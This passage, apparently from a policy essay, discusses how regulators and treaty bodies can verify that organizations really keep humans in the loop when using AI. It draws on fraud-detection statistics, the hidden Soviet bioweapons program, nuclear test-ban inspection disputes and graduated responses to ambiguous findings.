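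The estimate assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud. This is surely false, but any frauds the new auditors missed would put the normal detection rate below a third, so the estimate understates how much fraud stays hidden. The assumption that the two groups were equally honest matters more, because the ratio would exaggerate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had cheated more than others. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The estimated detection rate also varies with the type of misconduct, from 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed to 52 percent for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts.

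For a delegation limit, a detection rate of one third is probably too optimistic without a dedicated inspection program, because nominal review leaves less evidence than false accounts do. A regulator could measure the rate by deliberately repeating the Andersen comparison. For example, a regulator that supervises 400 organizations could pick 80 at random for exhaustive inspection, using outside data, planted errors and interviews with former staff. If it found violations at 12 of the 80 (15 percent), while ordinary inspections found them at 16 of the other 320 (5 percent), ordinary inspections would be detecting at most about a third of violators. With numbers this small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about one in six to two in three, so the regulator would need several years of results.

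### A state that deceives its treaty partners

A government can falsify records in several ministries at once, refuse entry to inspectors and threaten the families of people who talk. Visits and staff interviews are likely to fail first because they need the government's cooperation.

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program in this way. It was one of three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and took effect in 1975 but provided for no inspections. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1975 the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, to help develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Estimates of the program's peak workforce run as high as about 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

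The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave the first detailed account from a senior insider. That was more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. When British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied that the program existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the program in much more detail. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it the same year.

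If 60,000 people worked in the program for fourteen years and one of them exposed it, the chance that a given person would do so in a given year was about 1 in 840,000. Most of them knew only their own part of the work. But even if only 600 understood what the program was for, the chance would be 1 in 8,400, about 40 times lower than the 0.5 percent that seemed pessimistic for an insurer's staff. One defection is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it suggests that a large workforce gives much less protection in a police state than in a company.

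Inspections might not have exposed the program quickly either. One difficulty is that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note (cited in Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The 1991 visitors knew what to look for because they had Pasechnik's account.

The methods with the best chance of detecting a state's hidden violations use evidence it can't easily control, such as wreckage, survivors' accounts, intercepted messages and defectors. Bollinger and colleagues add procurement records and budgets, which they consider easy to collect and moderately useful for detecting when an institution relies on AI more than it admits. For example, an army that doubles its strikes while training fewer targeting officers should be questioned about its use of AI. But a closed state publishes few such figures, and the Soviet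 program's funding was secret.

### What several clean checks are worth together

An inspector will usually have more than one clean result to weigh. Suppose that, if the insurer is violating the limit, a sample of decision records would reveal it with probability 0.5, a test of the company's controls with probability 0.4, and an analysis of review times with probability 0.3. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals the violation is

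1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79.

But all three checks rely on the insurer's log. If managers have falsified it well enough to pass the sample, it may also pass the other two checks. The total detection probability is then only 0.5, the same as for the sample alone.

To judge a clean result, the inspector also needs an estimate of how likely a violation was beforehand. Call it v, and let P be the combined detection probability. If compliant organizations never trigger a false alarm, the chance of a violation after a clean result is

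v(1 − P) ÷ [v(1 − P) + 1 − v].

| Chance of a violation beforehand | After a clean result, if P = 0.79 | After a clean result, if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |

If the estimated chance of a violation is 20 percent before the checks, the shared log raises the chance that remains after a clean result from 5 to 11 percent. The starting estimate matters just as much, and nobody can measure it for a particular organization. The regulator could start with the violation rate from its exhaustive inspections and raise it for an insurer that has cut its clinical staff. Rival governments will start with very different estimates, so they may draw different conclusions from the same clean result.

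Repeating the checks every year helps less if some violators can evade all of them. Suppose three in ten violators falsify their logs so well that no check of the log can expose them, while the three checks each have an independent chance of catching the rest. One clean year then lowers the chance of a violation from 20 to 10 percent, and a second lowers it to 8. More clean years never bring it below 7 percent, because they can't rule out violators whose logs pass every check.

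If the regulator adds an insider channel that has a 30 percent chance of exposing any violator each year, five clean years bring the figure down to about 1 percent. The channel is weaker than the sample of records, but it helps more here because it doesn't depend on the log. Data from hospitals or a payroll company has the same advantage. An inspector should usually add a weaker check that uses outside evidence rather than improve a check of the log from 0.5 to 0.7.

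These checks are never fully independent. A company that falsifies its log may also frighten its staff, in which case five years without an insider report are little better evidence than one. A hospital owned by the insurer may not report unpaid claims. Inspectors should therefore ask whether one action by the organization could defeat both checks in any pair.

### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismograph readings were not always enough to distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious sites. According to Daley, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year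 did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspections.

A hypothetical example shows how little the dispute had to do with seismology. Suppose 50 tremors a year were suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of catching it, and seven would have had a 14 percent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of catching at least one would have been about 50 and 81 percent. So neither number of inspections could reliably catch a single test, but both had a fair chance of exposing a series of them. Scientists could calculate these odds, but deciding which risk to accept was up to a government.

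Daley adopts the view, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, that "adequate" verification is always a political settlement of this kind. Evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, but people can exploit the uncertainty that remains. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Opponents of a delegation limit could make the same argument, because they can always describe another way to fake a human decision.

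More inspections would have reassured Washington but also given it more chances to spy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarizes, consider this trade-off a main reason arms control is so rare. The access a state needs to judge compliance can also reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Daley adds that better analysis can make the problem worse, because a rival can extract more secrets from the same data. A government then restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on access.

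Even the hashes in the scheme for recording strikes would let a treaty body see how often an army attacks and when it is preparing an offensive, because they arrive when strikes happen. The army could try to hide this by sending a fixed number of hashes every hour, most of them for empty records, but requests to open a random share would gradually reveal how many were empty. Daley would let the inspected side check what inspectors had collected and kept, but concedes that some leakage is unavoidable.

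Supporters of imperfect checks point out that a check can deter violations even if it would often miss them. In the inspection game, the insurer complied once the detection probability exceeded 20 percent. Large violations are also the easiest to find. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost shareholders of American listed companies $254 billion in 2004, while complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost about $20 billion a year. By their calculation, the act would pay for itself if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent.

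Critics answer that weak checks give false assurance, as the inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites did, and put honest organizations at a disadvantage. An insurer that pays for 40,000 hours of real review has higher costs than a competitor that fakes those hours, yet both can show customers the same clean report. In the inspection game, if the chance of detection is 10 percent, the cheating insurer is on average $2 million a year better off than the honest one.

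In the game, each side seems to be right under different conditions. An imperfect check makes cheating unprofitable above the 20 percent threshold, but below it cheating is still profitable and honest insurers bear the costs. Large fines can lower that threshold for insurers. Between states, the penalty is often no more than a protest, so the checks would have to be very good to deter anyone. An imperfect regime is therefore easier to justify when it covers insurers than when it covers armies.

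Whoever sets the standard should set it before the first inspection. A legislature could require the regulator to have a 95 percent chance of detecting, within a year, that 1 percent of denials received only nominal review, and to report whether it had met that target. For treaties, Daley recommends that both sides test the methods together before their positions harden. One team could try to fake human approval while another tried to catch it, and a panel trusted by both sides could publish the success rates but not the tricks. Scientists developed much of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty in a similar way, but they took two decades, and AI is changing too fast for that.

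### Responding to ambiguous findings

Real checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the three checks together flag 79 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant organizations. If one organization in five is a violator, about a third of those flagged will be compliant. It would therefore be unjust to punish every flagged organization, but the checks are pointless if the flags are ignored.

Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, in roughly increasing order of severity. The table adapts them to delegation limits.

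| Response | At the insurer | Under a treaty on strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Managers explain why 300 reviews overlapped | A standing commission of experts discusses a missing hash |
| Investigate the suspicious area | The inspector examines ten times as many files from one office | The treaty body requests all of one unit's recordings for a month |
| Use more intrusive methods | Engineers read the code of the recording software | Cleared inspectors view material that is normally off limits |
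| Pause the activity | The model stops drafting denials | The unit stops using AI to propose targets |
| Impose a partial penalty | The insurer pays a reduced fine | Other members suspend some trade benefits |

Asking first takes little effort and will clear many of the innocent. A closer investigation takes the organization time and money, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. A pause needs more care, because patients suffer for the insurer's suspected offence if it stops processing claims while the regulator investigates. The law should therefore require the insurer to keep paying claims in the meantime. An army at war would probably refuse to pause at all.

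Partial penalties are the most contentious of the five, because they may fall on someone who has done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues propose them to stop an organization from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish, that add up to a large one. A fairer deterrent is to punish conduct that isn't in doubt, such as failing to produce a record or keeping clinicians from speaking to the inspector. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself.

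Each step should have a deadline, and if the organization hasn't resolved the question by then, the next step should follow. Daley also proposes that treaty members agree on the consequences in advance, when none of them knows who will face an accusation. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such sequence. In 1980, the United States asked the Soviet Union about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat, and that remained the official explanation until 1992.
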